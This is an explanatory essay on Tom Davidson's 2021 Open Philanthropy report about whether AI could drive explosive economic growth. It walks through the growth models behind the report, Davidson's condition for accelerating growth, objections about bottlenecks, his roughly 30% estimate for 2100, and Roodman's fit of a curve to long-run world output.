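# How the 2021 report on AI and explosive growth shaped the "most important century" argument and later models of AI takeoff

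## Growth theory and Open Philanthropy's research before the report

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation, published a report by its researcher Tom Davidson on whether artificial intelligence could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) measured the economy by gross world product (GWP), the total value of what the world produces in a year. He called growth "explosive" when GWP rises by more than 30% a year, and asked how likely that was before 2100. Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3% a year, doubling every 20 to 30 years, but at 30% it would double every two or three years. In a shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) illustrated this pace with the electrification of factories and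 homes in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had prompted the investigation, and he drew on it the same year in his "most important century" essays. In 2023 Davidson followed the report with a model of AI takeoff, the transition from AI that does some human work to AI that does all of it or more. The report and the later work both build on growth theory that economists had developed over the previous thirty years, and on Open Philanthropy's own research programme.

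### Why a grantmaker asked

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By its own count, it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). One of its focus areas was potential risks from advanced AI. How much funding that area deserved relative to other causes depended on how large the effects of AI would be and how soon they would come.

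Open Philanthropy's staff used the term "worldview investigations" for their long studies of the beliefs on which its spending was based. The term also appears in Open Philanthropy's records of a $188,558 grant to the research group Epoch for this kind of work. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that an investigation usually took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review.

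Several of these reports addressed questions related to Davidson's. Ajeya Cotra's draft on "biological anchors" (2020) estimated when AI developers could afford enough computation to train a transformative system, using the human brain and other biological reference points. She put the probability of such a system at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Her work drew on Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. In a separate report, Carlsmith examined whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe, and put the risk at roughly 5%. Davidson had also written a report on "semi-informative priors", in which he set aside most of what is known about current AI and considered how often researchers had reached comparable goals after a given amount of effort. His central estimate was about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100.

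The gap between 20% and 80% is large, even allowing for slightly different definitions of the target. Outsiders nevertheless took some of these reports as the organisation's own view. In the opening post of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a critic remembers staff describing Cotra and Carlsmith as representative of the organisation. The critic thinks Cotra's dates are too late and objects to Carlsmith's method of multiplying a chain of probabilities.

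Economics became relevant because Cotra's draft defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP to grow at around 20–30% a year. If economists had strong grounds for expecting growth of about 3% until 2100, they would have equally strong grounds for expecting no transformative AI this century, and her 80% estimate would be badly wrong. Davidson's task was to find out whether such grounds existed, which is narrower than forecasting growth. He spent so much of the report on theory because judging whether a trend will last requires an account of what produced it.

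### Research effort and the returns to ideas

Growth economists describe technological progress with a knowledge production function, an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and the existing level of technology. A common form is

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·R^λ

Here A is the level of technology, roughly how much an economy gets out of a given amount of labour and equipment, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. R is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries in a year, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive when old ideas help researchers find new ones, and it can be negative when only hard discoveries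 remain.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g = δ·R^λ / A^(1−φ). When φ = 1, the denominator equals 1, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth for ever, and doubling their number permanently raises the growth rate. Many models of the early 1990s had this property. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, pointed out that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts it, and proposed a modified model.

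In his version φ is below 1. As A rises, the denominator rises with it, so a constant research staff achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains. Growth can hold steady only if R^λ grows as fast as A^(1−φ), which gives a long-run rate of

g = λ × (growth rate of research effort) / (1 − φ)

If λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, research effort that grows by 1% a year sustains technological growth of 2% a year. If the effort stops growing, that growth rate falls towards zero. Because φ is positive, past ideas help researchers find new ones, but not enough to keep the growth rate up without increasing effort. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Research drives progress inside the model, but the long-run pace depends on population growth, which is set outside it, because the share of people who do research cannot rise for ever.

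The best-known evidence for φ below 1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with its results across industries, products and firms. It found that effort was rising substantially while productivity per researcher was falling sharply. Its standard example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. Twenty doublings over some forty years multiply chip density about a millionfold. If an 18-fold rise in researchers was just enough to keep the pace constant, then with λ = 1, φ is roughly 0.8. Research in this industry has been unusually productive, and φ may well be lower elsewhere.

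The United Nations expects population growth to slow over this century. With φ below 1, slower growth in the number of researchers means slower growth in income, so in 2021 the theory that best fitted the recent past suggested that explosive growth was unlikely.

### The feedback that population growth once supplied

The same equation gives a very different result if research effort responds to technology. Unlike other goods, an idea can be used by any number of people at once, a property economists call nonrivalry. Doubling the world's workers, land and equipment would double output with existing ideas, and better ideas would then more than double it. Jones (2004) derives increasing returns to scale from this property in *Growth and Ideas*.

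Increasing returns produce acceleration only when the inputs are what Davidson calls accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them. Machines have always been accumulable. For most of history people were too, because more food allowed more children to survive, and some of those children had ideas that yielded more food. Davidson gives the example of a population that doubles with every hundred new ideas. A small population might take 3,000 years to find the first hundred. After doubling, it might find the next hundred in 1,000 years, and after doubling again, it might find another hundred in 300.

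Suppose for simplicity that population, and hence research effort, rises in proportion to technology. Replacing R with A in the knowledge production function gives dA/dt proportional to A^(φ+λ), and a growth rate proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). With λ = 1, growth speeds up whenever φ is above zero. At φ = 0.5, the growth rate doubles each time technology quadruples. Ideas still get harder to find, as in the semi-endogenous case, but the number of people looking for them grows fast enough to more than compensate. Economists call growth superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time.

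The economist Michael Kremer tested this growth feedback in 1993 with a natural experiment. He took five regions that had developed in isolation and ranked them by population in 10,000 BCE and by level of technology in 1500. The two rankings matched perfectly. The probability of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 120, so the result is some evidence for the feedback, but five is a very small sample and, as Davidson notes, there are other explanations. Eurasia, for instance, seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Most papers on very long-run growth instead attribute the rise in the growth rate to a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution, and the ancient data are too poor to show which account is right.

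From about 1880, rising output stopped leading to more people in the richer countries. Incomes kept rising, but parents had fewer children, a shift called the demographic transition. World population kept growing for other reasons, while extra output made people richer and better educated. In the equation, R no longer followed A, and the economy returned to the semi-endogenous case, in which the growth of research effort sets a steady growth rate. Income per head at the economic frontier has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. Davidson's colleague David Roodman had fitted a model of the older, accelerating pattern to twelve thousand years of data, and much of the 2021 report assesses how far that pattern can be trusted now.

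### Machines in place of people

If machines could do the work of researchers and everyone else, economic output could again be used to increase the number of minds at work. This idea was published more than twenty years before Davidson's report, so any influence the report had cannot come from discovering it. Earlier writers disagreed mainly about how completely machines would have to replace people, which they expressed using a quantity called the elasticity of substitution.

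The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another in production. A bakery with one baker and one oven might make one batch of bread an hour, with both inputs carrying equal weight. If the elasticity between ovens and bakers is 0.5, a hundred ovens would raise output to just under two batches an hour, and no number of ovens would raise it past two, because there is still only one baker. If the elasticity is 2, a hundred ovens would yield about 30 batches and ten thousand about 2,550. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much there is of the other, but when it is above 1, output can keep growing through increases in the plentiful input alone. The elasticity between ordinary ovens and bakers is surely below 1, but it might be higher for an oven that mixes, shapes and loads its own dough.

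The economist Robin Hanson announced the first of these models to an online mailing list on 30 September 1998, under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. A later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes a standard growth model and counts as labour both human work and the work of machines intelligent enough to substitute for it. Its assumptions are deliberately cautious: general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. In the model, the economy grows by 4.3% a year while computers only assist people. Computers then account for 2% of production, but their price falls so fast that they supply about 40% of technological progress. Once machines are cheap enough to take over human jobs, the falling price also applies to labour's 25% share, and growth rises to 45% a year,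 a doubling every 18 months. If some jobs, with a share of 5%, are reserved for humans, the doubling time lengthens only to 27 months.

This is explosive growth by Davidson's definition, but it involves no feedback through ideas, because Hanson assumed that technology improves at a fixed pace whatever the economy does. Growth moves to a higher rate and stays there. Hanson tried a variant in which technology improves with accumulated production experience. In that variant, cutting the human share of production from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady rate and growth accelerates without end. Results this sensitive to a change of 0.01 in one parameter are of little use for predicting dates or magnitudes, and Hanson himself set the variant aside in favour of the more cautious model with a fixed pace of technological progress. He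 also mentioned a projection from historical trends that had the economy moving to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, which has not happened.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) argued that whether growth accelerates depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, which improves rapidly, and the rest of the economy. If the two are poor substitutes, fast progress in computing eventually stops mattering because, as he observed, consumers may love their iPhones but cannot eat what they produce. If the elasticity exceeds 1, information capital takes over a growing share of production and growth accelerates. With a fixed labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, his simulated growth rate goes off the chart after about 70 years. The pace of innovation never changes in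 this simulation, as the Overcoming Bias reply *Failed Singularity Model* points out, so all the acceleration comes from capital that produces more capital.

Nordhaus then looked for signs of such a takeover in American data. Five of his seven tests came out negative; productivity growth, for example, had drifted slightly down since 1949. The two positive results were a rising share of income going to capital and a rising share of information products within the capital stock. He extrapolated those trends and estimated that growth might pass 20% a year in a century or more. He rightly called this kind of projection primitive, since capital's share had been climbing clearly only since about 2000 and nobody had a good explanation for it. The tests are good evidence that no acceleration was under way by the early 2010s, but much weaker evidence about what would follow from a machine that could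 do most human jobs, since no such machine existed in the period they covered.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones came closest to Davidson's later argument because they put automation inside the knowledge production function. Their 2017 working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, later a book chapter, treated research as a set of tasks, each done either by people or by capital. When capital does all of them, the equation becomes dA/dt = K·A^φ, where K is the stock of machines. Better technology raises output, some of the output becomes new machines, and the machines find further ideas. Growth then accelerates if φ is above zero, the same condition as in the simplified population example, and in the model output reaches infinity at a finite date.

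Short of full automation, their results depend on the elasticity. Below 1, which they considered the natural case, human researchers remain the weak link. A single wave of automation raises the level of output and leaves long-run growth where it was, as long as φ is below 1. Continuous automation does better. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year, a fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth can settle at a permanently higher rate without exploding. At an elasticity of exactly 1, output can explode even though people still do some of the work. In one of their examples machines perform half the tasks in both production and research, and that is enough if technology has a strong enough effect on output. (A note by Charles Jones on his posted copy concedes an error in the proof, which the economist Philip Trammell found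 and repaired.)

The same chapter contains most of the objections that critics would later raise against Davidson. Some essential task may be hard to automate. New ideas may become so scarce that φ falls to zero or below, in which case searching more cleverly would not help much; as Aghion and his co-authors put it, AI might fix the fishermen without changing "what is in the pond". Physical processes may also be hard to improve. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations, which face thermodynamic limits, have improved modestly, and economic growth has not sped up. The chapter treats growth as constrained by whatever is essential and hard to improve, but leaves open how tight that constraint is.

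Davidson said he had most closely studied papers by Hanson, Nordhaus and Aghion et al., along with a draft survey of the field by Trammell and Anton Korinek. In a later version of that survey, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it on its own.

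## The 2021 report on whether AI could bring explosive growth

Existing growth models led to opposite answers to Davidson's question, depending on whether people or machines do the work. Davidson worked out what each model required for growth to speed up, compared those requirements with measured values, and used the results to estimate the probability of explosive growth.

At Davidson's threshold of 30% growth a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. For his final estimate, he also required the fast growth to begin before 2100 and to last more than ten years, long enough to multiply income per head about fourteen times. At that pace, he notes in the companion piece, it would have taken the world four years to go from the first commercial mobile phone, in 1983, to 3.5 billion smartphone users. Some fields could lag as long as others made up the difference.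 Fundamental physics, for example, might advance no faster than it does today. He added that such growth would not necessarily be good.

### Three stories about future growth

Davidson groups forecasts for the rest of the century into three "stories". In the standard story, the steady growth of the past 150 years continues to 2100, perhaps with some slowing or a rise to 4%. The explosive growth story is based on a much longer trend. Annual growth in world output first reached 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the next tenfold rise looks only decades away. The ignorance story suits people who trust neither extrapolation. Growth has risen before for reasons nobody fully understands, so on this view it would be rash to rule out another rise.

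Most professional forecasts belong to the standard story. Economists who project output to 2100 generally take the pace of technological progress as given and estimate it from data after 1900. Statistical forecasts assume that growth varies around a fixed long-run average of about 2%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so 30% growth would be more than 25 standard deviations above the average. That figure is not very informative, because a model with a fixed average cannot represent a lasting change in the growth rate.

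Davidson calls a survey of economists the most compelling evidence against explosive growth that the standard story offers. In the survey, which Christensen and colleagues published in 2018, economists expected world income per head to grow by about 2.1% a year to 2100, and none gave more than a 10% chance to an average above 6%. But Davidson points out that the organisers showed participants growth figures for the twentieth century only and never asked about outcomes with less than a 10% chance, and that the participants rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. The survey also bears less directly on his question than it first seems to, because it asked about average growth over many decades. Ten years of 30% growth and seventy years of 2% growth would average only about 5% a year.

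Davidson also rejects the explosive growth story, at least as a simple extrapolation of past growth. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median date for the first year of explosive growth, but models of this kind assume that more output still leads to more people. Davidson thinks they are reliable only if AI restores that link.

He doesn't assign numerical weights to the three stories. Based on the historical trends alone, he would rely on the standard story for the near future and increasingly on the explosive one over longer horizons. Theory then shifts him toward both slower and explosive growth, because he puts about 75% on the view that population growth explains the steady rise in incomes over the past century. That view implies slower growth by default, but explosive growth if machines can replace people.

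Davidson's review counts most heavily against the most familiar forecast, that growth will stay at 2% forever. In most models that explain technological progress, growth stays constant only if some parameter takes one exact value. For example, past discoveries both help and hinder new research, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. The Nobel laureate Robert Solow said of one such model that you would have to "believe in the tooth fairy". Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020) is the most serious attempt Davidson found to avoid the problem. In that model, new firms hold growth steady by continually diluting research spending. The model also implies that banning new firms would send output to infinity in finite time, and Davidson was impressed but not persuaded. He still gave steady growth a roughly 25% chance of lasting until 2100.

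### The condition for accelerating growth

The economic core of the report is a question about feedback: under what conditions does extra output produce enough new machines and ideas to raise the growth rate? A stripped-down version of Davidson's models gives the answer in a few lines. Let output be

Y = A·K^α

where A is technology and K is the stock of everything the economy can accumulate by saving. The exponent α (alpha) measures how strongly output responds to K. At α = 0.4, doubling K raises output by 32%, and at α = 1 it doubles output. Values below 1 mean that something else, such as land or the number of workers, is in fixed supply.

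The economy saves a fraction s of its output and turns it into more K, so dK/dt = s·Y, leaving out wear and tear. Suppose also that K does all the research. The knowledge production function is then dA/dt = δ·A^φ·K^λ, and the two growth rates are

g_K = s·A / K^(1−α)

g_A = δ·K^λ / A^(1−φ)

More technology speeds up the building of machines, and more machines speed up technology. Each stock also slows its own growth as it gets larger, because it appears in its own denominator. So g_K rises only while g_A is greater than (1−α)·g_K, and g_A rises only while λ·g_K is greater than (1−φ)·g_A. With α and φ both below 1, the two can hold together only if λ is greater than (1−α)(1−φ), or

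λ / [(1−φ)(1−α)] > 1

The left-hand side measures the strength of the loop. If K grew by 1% a year, technology would settle at growth of λ/(1−φ) per cent. If technology grew by 1% a year, K would settle at 1/(1−α) per cent. The product of the two is what remains of a 1% push after one trip round the loop. Above 1 the push comes back larger and growth accelerates. Below 1 it comes back smaller, and growth fades unless something outside the loop, such as a rising population, sustains it. (The report states the condition for a fuller model with workers and land. Philip Trammell found an error in its proof and supplied a corrected one.)

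For the American economy, Bloom and his co-authors estimated φ at −2.1, taking λ to be 1. This makes (1−φ)/λ equal to 3.1, so research effort must grow by 3.1% a year to sustain 1% growth in technology. That is far more pessimistic than their figure for computer chips. Economists usually estimate α from capital's share of income, which is now about 40%. The strength of the loop is then (1/3.1)/0.6, or 0.54, so any boost to growth shrinks by roughly half each time it goes around the loop. α would have to exceed about 0.68 for the loop's strength to rise above 1.

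Even 0.54 is too high for the present economy, since people still do most of the research. In Davidson's worked example, capital has a 40% share in both research and production. The loop is then only about a fifth as strong as it needs to be, and the capital share would have to pass 75% in both activities. He thought this unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by 2100, and noted that the share had risen by 5% in the previous twenty years. If he meant percentage points, the share would take 140 years to reach 75% at that rate, so reaching it this century would require a faster rise.

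AI could do that by making labour accumulable. Suppose capital has an exponent of 0.4, labour 0.5, and land and other fixed resources 0.1. Only capital can be built up through saving, so α is 0.4. Davidson imagines that Google announces robots able to do any human job for less than a person costs. The labour force would then include robots, which the economy can build. Once robots greatly outnumber people, labour behaves like capital, so the two exponents add up and α becomes 0.9. The strength of the loop rises to 3.2, and growth would still accelerate even if ideas became about three times as hard to find as Bloom and his co-authors estimated.

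Under the pessimistic estimate of research productivity, growth accelerates by a comfortable margin only if machines take over both research and production. If they take over research while production still depends on human workers, more machines add almost nothing directly to output, so α is effectively zero and the strength of the loop is 0.32. If machines take over production while people still do the research, the loop through ideas is missing. Growth can still accelerate in that case, because slowly improving technology makes machines better at producing more machines, but in the report's models this happens only if no input, such as land, is fixed.

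Even if growth keeps accelerating, it may take a long time to reach 30%. In the simplified model with α at 0.9, once the two growth rates have settled into a constant ratio, output growth takes about 200 years to rise from 3% to 30%. Starting from 10%, it takes 46 years, and from 20%, only 12. The date of explosive growth therefore depends heavily on how far growth jumps when AI first replaces workers, which depends on how much machine labour a year's savings can buy. Suppose machines produced output equal to their cost each year, and the economy saved 40% of output and lost 10% of its machines to wear. If no inputs were fixed, it would grow by 30% a year even without new ideas. Davidson allowed a few decades for growth to build up, though he suspected that years would be enough.

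### How much automation is enough

Explosive growth may not require full replacement of human labour, although that is the simplest case to model. In the example above, automating a fraction of labour's tasks transfers the same fraction of labour's exponent to capital. Automating a little over half of the tasks would therefore raise α above 0.68, provided machines also did all the research.

Davidson rightly puts limited weight on tipping points of this kind, because they appear only when the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is exactly 1. He puts more weight on models in which the crucial event is the elasticity rising above 1. But those models assume that machines can replace people equally well in every part of the economy.

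He gives most weight to the task-based model of Aghion and his co-authors, in which growth depends mainly on how fast tasks are automated. Growth accelerates if machines take over a rising share of the remaining human tasks each year (say half in the first year, two-thirds in the second and three-quarters in the third) and technology keeps improving in the background. This is true even though some human work is always left. But the model assumes that displaced workers move smoothly into the remaining jobs. It also can't sensibly represent new kinds of work, because adding a task to the model can only lower output.

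Davidson concluded from these models that explosive growth would need AI that greatly speeds up automation across production, research and the adoption of new technology. His shorthand for this was a "virtual worker", an AI that could do anything a top-quality human worker could do remotely. Such a system could not lay bricks, but Davidson believed it would soon lead to the robotics needed for physical work. The argument depends heavily on this belief, for which the report gives no reasons.

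### A century without acceleration

Farms, factories and offices have automated a great deal of work since 1900, but growth in the leading economies has not risen. It has not risen even though those economies also devote a larger share of their resources to research than they once did. Anyone who expects AI to speed up growth has to explain why it would differ from earlier automation.

Davidson answers with the example of a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person assembles the sandwich, the person's speed limits the number of sandwiches, however fast the machines run. Similarly, as agricultural productivity soared, people had enough to eat, food became cheap, and farming shrank to a small part of the economy, so further improvements in it hardly affect total output. On this account, partial automation keeps shifting the constraint to the work not yet automated,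 and only something close to full automation removes it.

With a capital share of 40%, the feedback loop is too weak to accelerate growth, so the theory predicts a century without acceleration, which is consistent with the record. But theories with no feedback predict the same thing, so the data since 1900 do not show which is right. Davidson accepts that during the period with good statistics labour has not been accumulable, meaning that reinvesting output has not increased its supply. He also accepts that this is a reason for caution about what the models imply if labour becomes accumulable.

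A rival explanation for the end of acceleration is that research became harder. Charles Jones fitted a φ of 0.5 to the last ten thousand years and roughly −2 to the twentieth-century United States. Davidson replies that growth would have kept accelerating at either value if population had continued to follow output. At −2.1, however, that holds only if land and other fixed inputs have an exponent below about 0.32, and the high-end estimate he cites for land's share, taken from sharecropping contracts, is one third. His reply is therefore borderline for a farming economy but more secure for a modern one, where land matters much less.

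The present economy might still contain early signs of a takeoff. Davidson thought the mostly negative results of Nordhaus's tests made explosive growth before 2040 less likely but had little bearing on the second half of the century. He suggested one possible early sign, the market for deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. One industry forecast had this market growing by 42% a year from 2017 to 2023, but he conceded that many small sectors grow this fast without ever affecting overall economic growth. He could not determine how many years of warning to expect.

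### Physical limits and slow experiments

In some of the report's models, output reaches infinity at a finite date, which is impossible. Davidson does not consider this a serious objection, since scientific theories often work well within a certain range and fail outside it. An economy could still grow a thousandfold before running into physical limits. The defence is sound, but those limits would restrict how long explosive growth could last. Ten years of it would multiply output by 14, and fifty years by about half a million.

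A more specific worry is that some essential process, such as power generation, reaches its physical limit and holds back everything else. Davidson replies that even if technology could improve no further, fully automated production could expand quickly because machines would keep building more machines. But here he leaves out the fixed inputs that he includes elsewhere. If land and resources have an exponent of 0.1 in the production function and technology stays fixed, growth slows as machines accumulate. The slowdown is gradual. Ignoring depreciation, a thousandfold increase in the stock of machines halves its growth rate, so an economy that started well above 30% annual growth could stay above 30% for some time. If resources were harder to replace than this model assumes, growth would slow much sooner.

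He also argues that the economy contains a huge number of essential tasks, none of which has yet permanently stopped productivity growth. But that growth has been only a few per cent a year, and a process that has kept pace with 2% growth might not keep pace with 30%.

In the companion piece, Davidson counts bottlenecks among the strongest objections to explosive growth, and his possible examples include slow experiments and the supply of raw materials. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for the disease to respond, whoever designed it. His replies in the report are general. He argues that the rewards for removing any bottleneck would be very large, and that only one country would need to succeed. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, so 30% a year is only about three times the rate a large economy has already reached. He adds that some firms grow by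 30% a year under human management, that AI workers could think much faster than people, and that bacteria can double in number in ten minutes.

These examples show that rapid expansion is possible when the design already exists. China was adopting technology that other countries had developed, and bacteria copy themselves. Neither had to wait for the results of new experiments, but the objection is about growth that does. Faster thinking would help researchers choose better experiments and waste fewer of them, but it would not shorten the time cells take to divide.

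The condition for acceleration shows roughly how much delay the argument can absorb. With α at 0.9, growth still accelerates as long as (1−φ)/λ stays below 10. The measured value is 3.1, so research could become considerably less responsive to effort without breaking the loop. But if each step in a sequence of experiments took a fixed minimum time, extra researchers would add nothing beyond some point. Davidson said he had spent very little time on bottlenecks, and he called the arguments on both sides inconclusive. His estimates of their effect don't rest on a study of any particular bottleneck. In the main text he puts the chance that one of them prevents 30% growth at less than 50%, and he uses 25% in the appendix where he builds his estimate.

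### Work that stays human

People might also keep some jobs indefinitely, either because machines cannot do them or because customers want a person. Davidson mentions carers, athletes and priests. He doubts that any job would stay beyond machines' abilities. People have a finite range of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks, and machines that matched all of them would learn any new job as quickly as people do. Firms could also reorganise their work to avoid tasks that machines could not do.

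A preference for human workers is harder to overcome with technology. Davidson answers that preferences differ, so a single group that did not care who did the work could grow explosively and eventually dominate world output. He adds that if everyone else spent nearly all their income on human services, they would spend almost nothing on resources and weapons, and would lose power to those who did. The argument is plausible over a long period of competition between states, but it is weaker as a forecast for the next eighty years because it assumes that such a group exists, controls enough territory and materials to expand, and meets no interference.

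In his remaining reply, he concedes that human tasks will eventually limit growth but argues that a surge could come first. While carers are a small part of the economy, output of everything else can multiply and raise the total. The surge ends when people spend most of their money on care. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* supports this possibility. In its model, automation that takes less than about ten years can cause a short burst of explosive growth even if some work still requires people.

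The possible size of the burst depends on how much work only humans can do. With the bakery's elasticity of 0.5, human-only tasks that start at 5% of spending and never expand would cap output at twenty times its starting level, however abundant everything else became. If they started at 10%, the cap would be ten times. Ten years of 30% growth multiplies output almost fourteen times, so a surge would meet Davidson's definition only if human-only tasks started below about 7% of spending. The cap is higher if people who lose other jobs can move into the remaining ones, and doubling the number of carers would double it. A temporary explosion is therefore possible, but only if automation is both fast and nearly complete.

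Diminishing returns cause a similar problem in research. Even if machines did all the science, growth would eventually slow if φ were below zero and human workers still limited production. The reply Davidson found most convincing is that automating a task is itself a kind of research, so automated researchers would go on to automate production. He also sketches a model in which ideas are generally hard to find, but easier to find in the technologies used to make more AI. For computer hardware φ is about 0.8, and he cites data from Besiroglu (2020) that imply about 0.85 for machine-learning software. If λ is 1, these values make the loop about five to seven times as strong as explosive growth requires, even with α at zero. The number of AI systems could then grow explosively and drive progress elsewhere. The sketch assumes that progress in computing carries over to medicine, construction and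 energy, where experiments and materials may matter more than the supply of researchers.

### The estimate for 2100

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He based this estimate on a series of judgements that other people can change one at a time.

Davidson first estimated the probability that a virtual worker would exist by 2080, which would leave twenty years for growth to build up. Using Cotra's framework, he put it at 50%, closer to her low-end estimate than to her best guess of 70%. He took 45% from surveys of AI researchers and 15% from his own earlier report on comparable research goals. He gave Cotra's framework a weight of 0.7 and the other two 0.15 each, which produced an overall estimate of about 45%.

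He then estimated an 80% chance that AI of this kind would push growth to explosive rates if no unforeseen bottleneck intervened. He started with his confidence in theories that attribute growth mainly to new ideas, raised it to 90% because several other theories have the same implication, and lowered it to 80% in case none of the theories holds in an economy where machines can replace people entirely. A 25% chance that a bottleneck intervenes reduces the estimate to 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Multiplying this by the 45% chance that such AI is developed gives 27%. A 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI, perhaps through brain emulation or biotechnology, adds about one percentage point.

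Davidson acknowledged that his estimate was less precise than it looked, and wrote that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. If he had estimated the 60% step without breaking it into parts, he would have chosen about 75%. He was willing to defend as robust the claim that the probability exceeds 10%, which he derived from a more than 30% chance of getting the AI in time and a more than one-third chance that explosive growth would follow.

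The timing of AI affects the result more than any other input. Replacing Davidson's 45% with Cotra's best guess of 70% raises the probability of explosive growth to about 42% under the same economic assumptions. Using the 15% from his earlier report lowers it to 9%, below the level he called robust. Readers who accept every economic step can therefore still reach estimates that differ by a factor of four or more.

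Davidson gave most of the remaining probability to slower growth. He saw about a 40% chance that growth in world income per head would fall below 1.5% a year, a 25% chance that it would stay between 1.5% and 5%, and an 8% chance of a lasting rise above 5% that stops short of 30%. (He rounded the figures, so they add up to slightly more than 100%.) He expected growth to slow without a major advance in AI.

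His open questions indicate what could change his view, though he did not list findings that would reverse it. He wanted to know why economists give explosive growth such low probabilities, and what they think of the arguments for it. A convincing theory in which incomes keep growing steadily while population growth slows would strengthen the standard story. Better evidence on bottlenecks could shift the estimate either way, as could a finding that research goes through long easy and difficult periods, so that twentieth-century returns are a poor guide to the twenty-first. He also suggested studying Britain before the Industrial Revolution to learn which sectors speed up before the whole economy does, and how many years earlier. He proposed watching capital's share of income in the present economy, since a rise from 40% towards 75% would suggest that explosive growth was near.

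## The long-run growth record and the report's first reviewers

Davidson's explosive growth story, in which growth keeps accelerating as it has for ten thousand years, came from his colleague David Roodman. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted an equation to the record since farming began and found that it pointed to infinite output within decades. Later that year, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that nobody knows the early record well enough to fit an equation to it. Both men read drafts of the 2021 report, as did several economists. Most of the economists worried less about the early record than about what people would buy once machines could make almost everything.

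### Fitting a curve to twelve thousand years

Roodman's series gives GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in 1990 dollars. It starts at $1.6 billion and ends at $73.6 trillion. The starting figure is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, a common figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above subsistence until 1800, so the early part of the series is mainly population estimates converted into dollars. The gap between data points is 5,000 years at the start of the series and nine years at the end.

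The simplest superexponential curve makes the growth rate depend on a power of output:

g = s·Y^B

Here Y is GWP and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by nearly half and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only a little over three times as long as the first, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and joked that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

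Roodman hoped that allowing for chance would make infinite GWP possible but not inevitable. He used stochastic calculus to build random shocks into the growth process, so that a plague in one century also affects growth in the next. He then used the fitted model to generate alternative histories from the same starting point. In a set of 20, one economy took off by 3000 BCE and others had still not taken off by 5000 CE. In a set of 10,000, actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, which is a good fit.

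But the model still predicts that GWP will become infinite. Starting from GWP in 2019, it gives a median date of 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that this never happens. These figures assume that the model's structure is correct. Because its equation can't represent a lasting change in how growth works, such extreme odds are useless as an estimate of what will happen in the world.

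Roodman tested the model fourteen times, each time fitting it to the data up to one date and comparing its simulations with the next actual figure. With data through 1700, gross world product in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile of the simulated values. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though those fits included the fast growth that came before. The four figures since 1990 all fell at low percentiles. If the model were correct, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles, so the clusters suggest that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model allows.

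Recent growth fell far enough short of the model's prediction to delay the projected date by about 20 years. On a smooth version of the curve, the time left before GWP reaches infinity is 1/(B·g), where g is its annual growth rate. For GWP to reach infinity in 2047, it would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. It had actually doubled since 2000, an average of 3.7% a year, and at that rate the formula gives nearly fifty years instead of 28.

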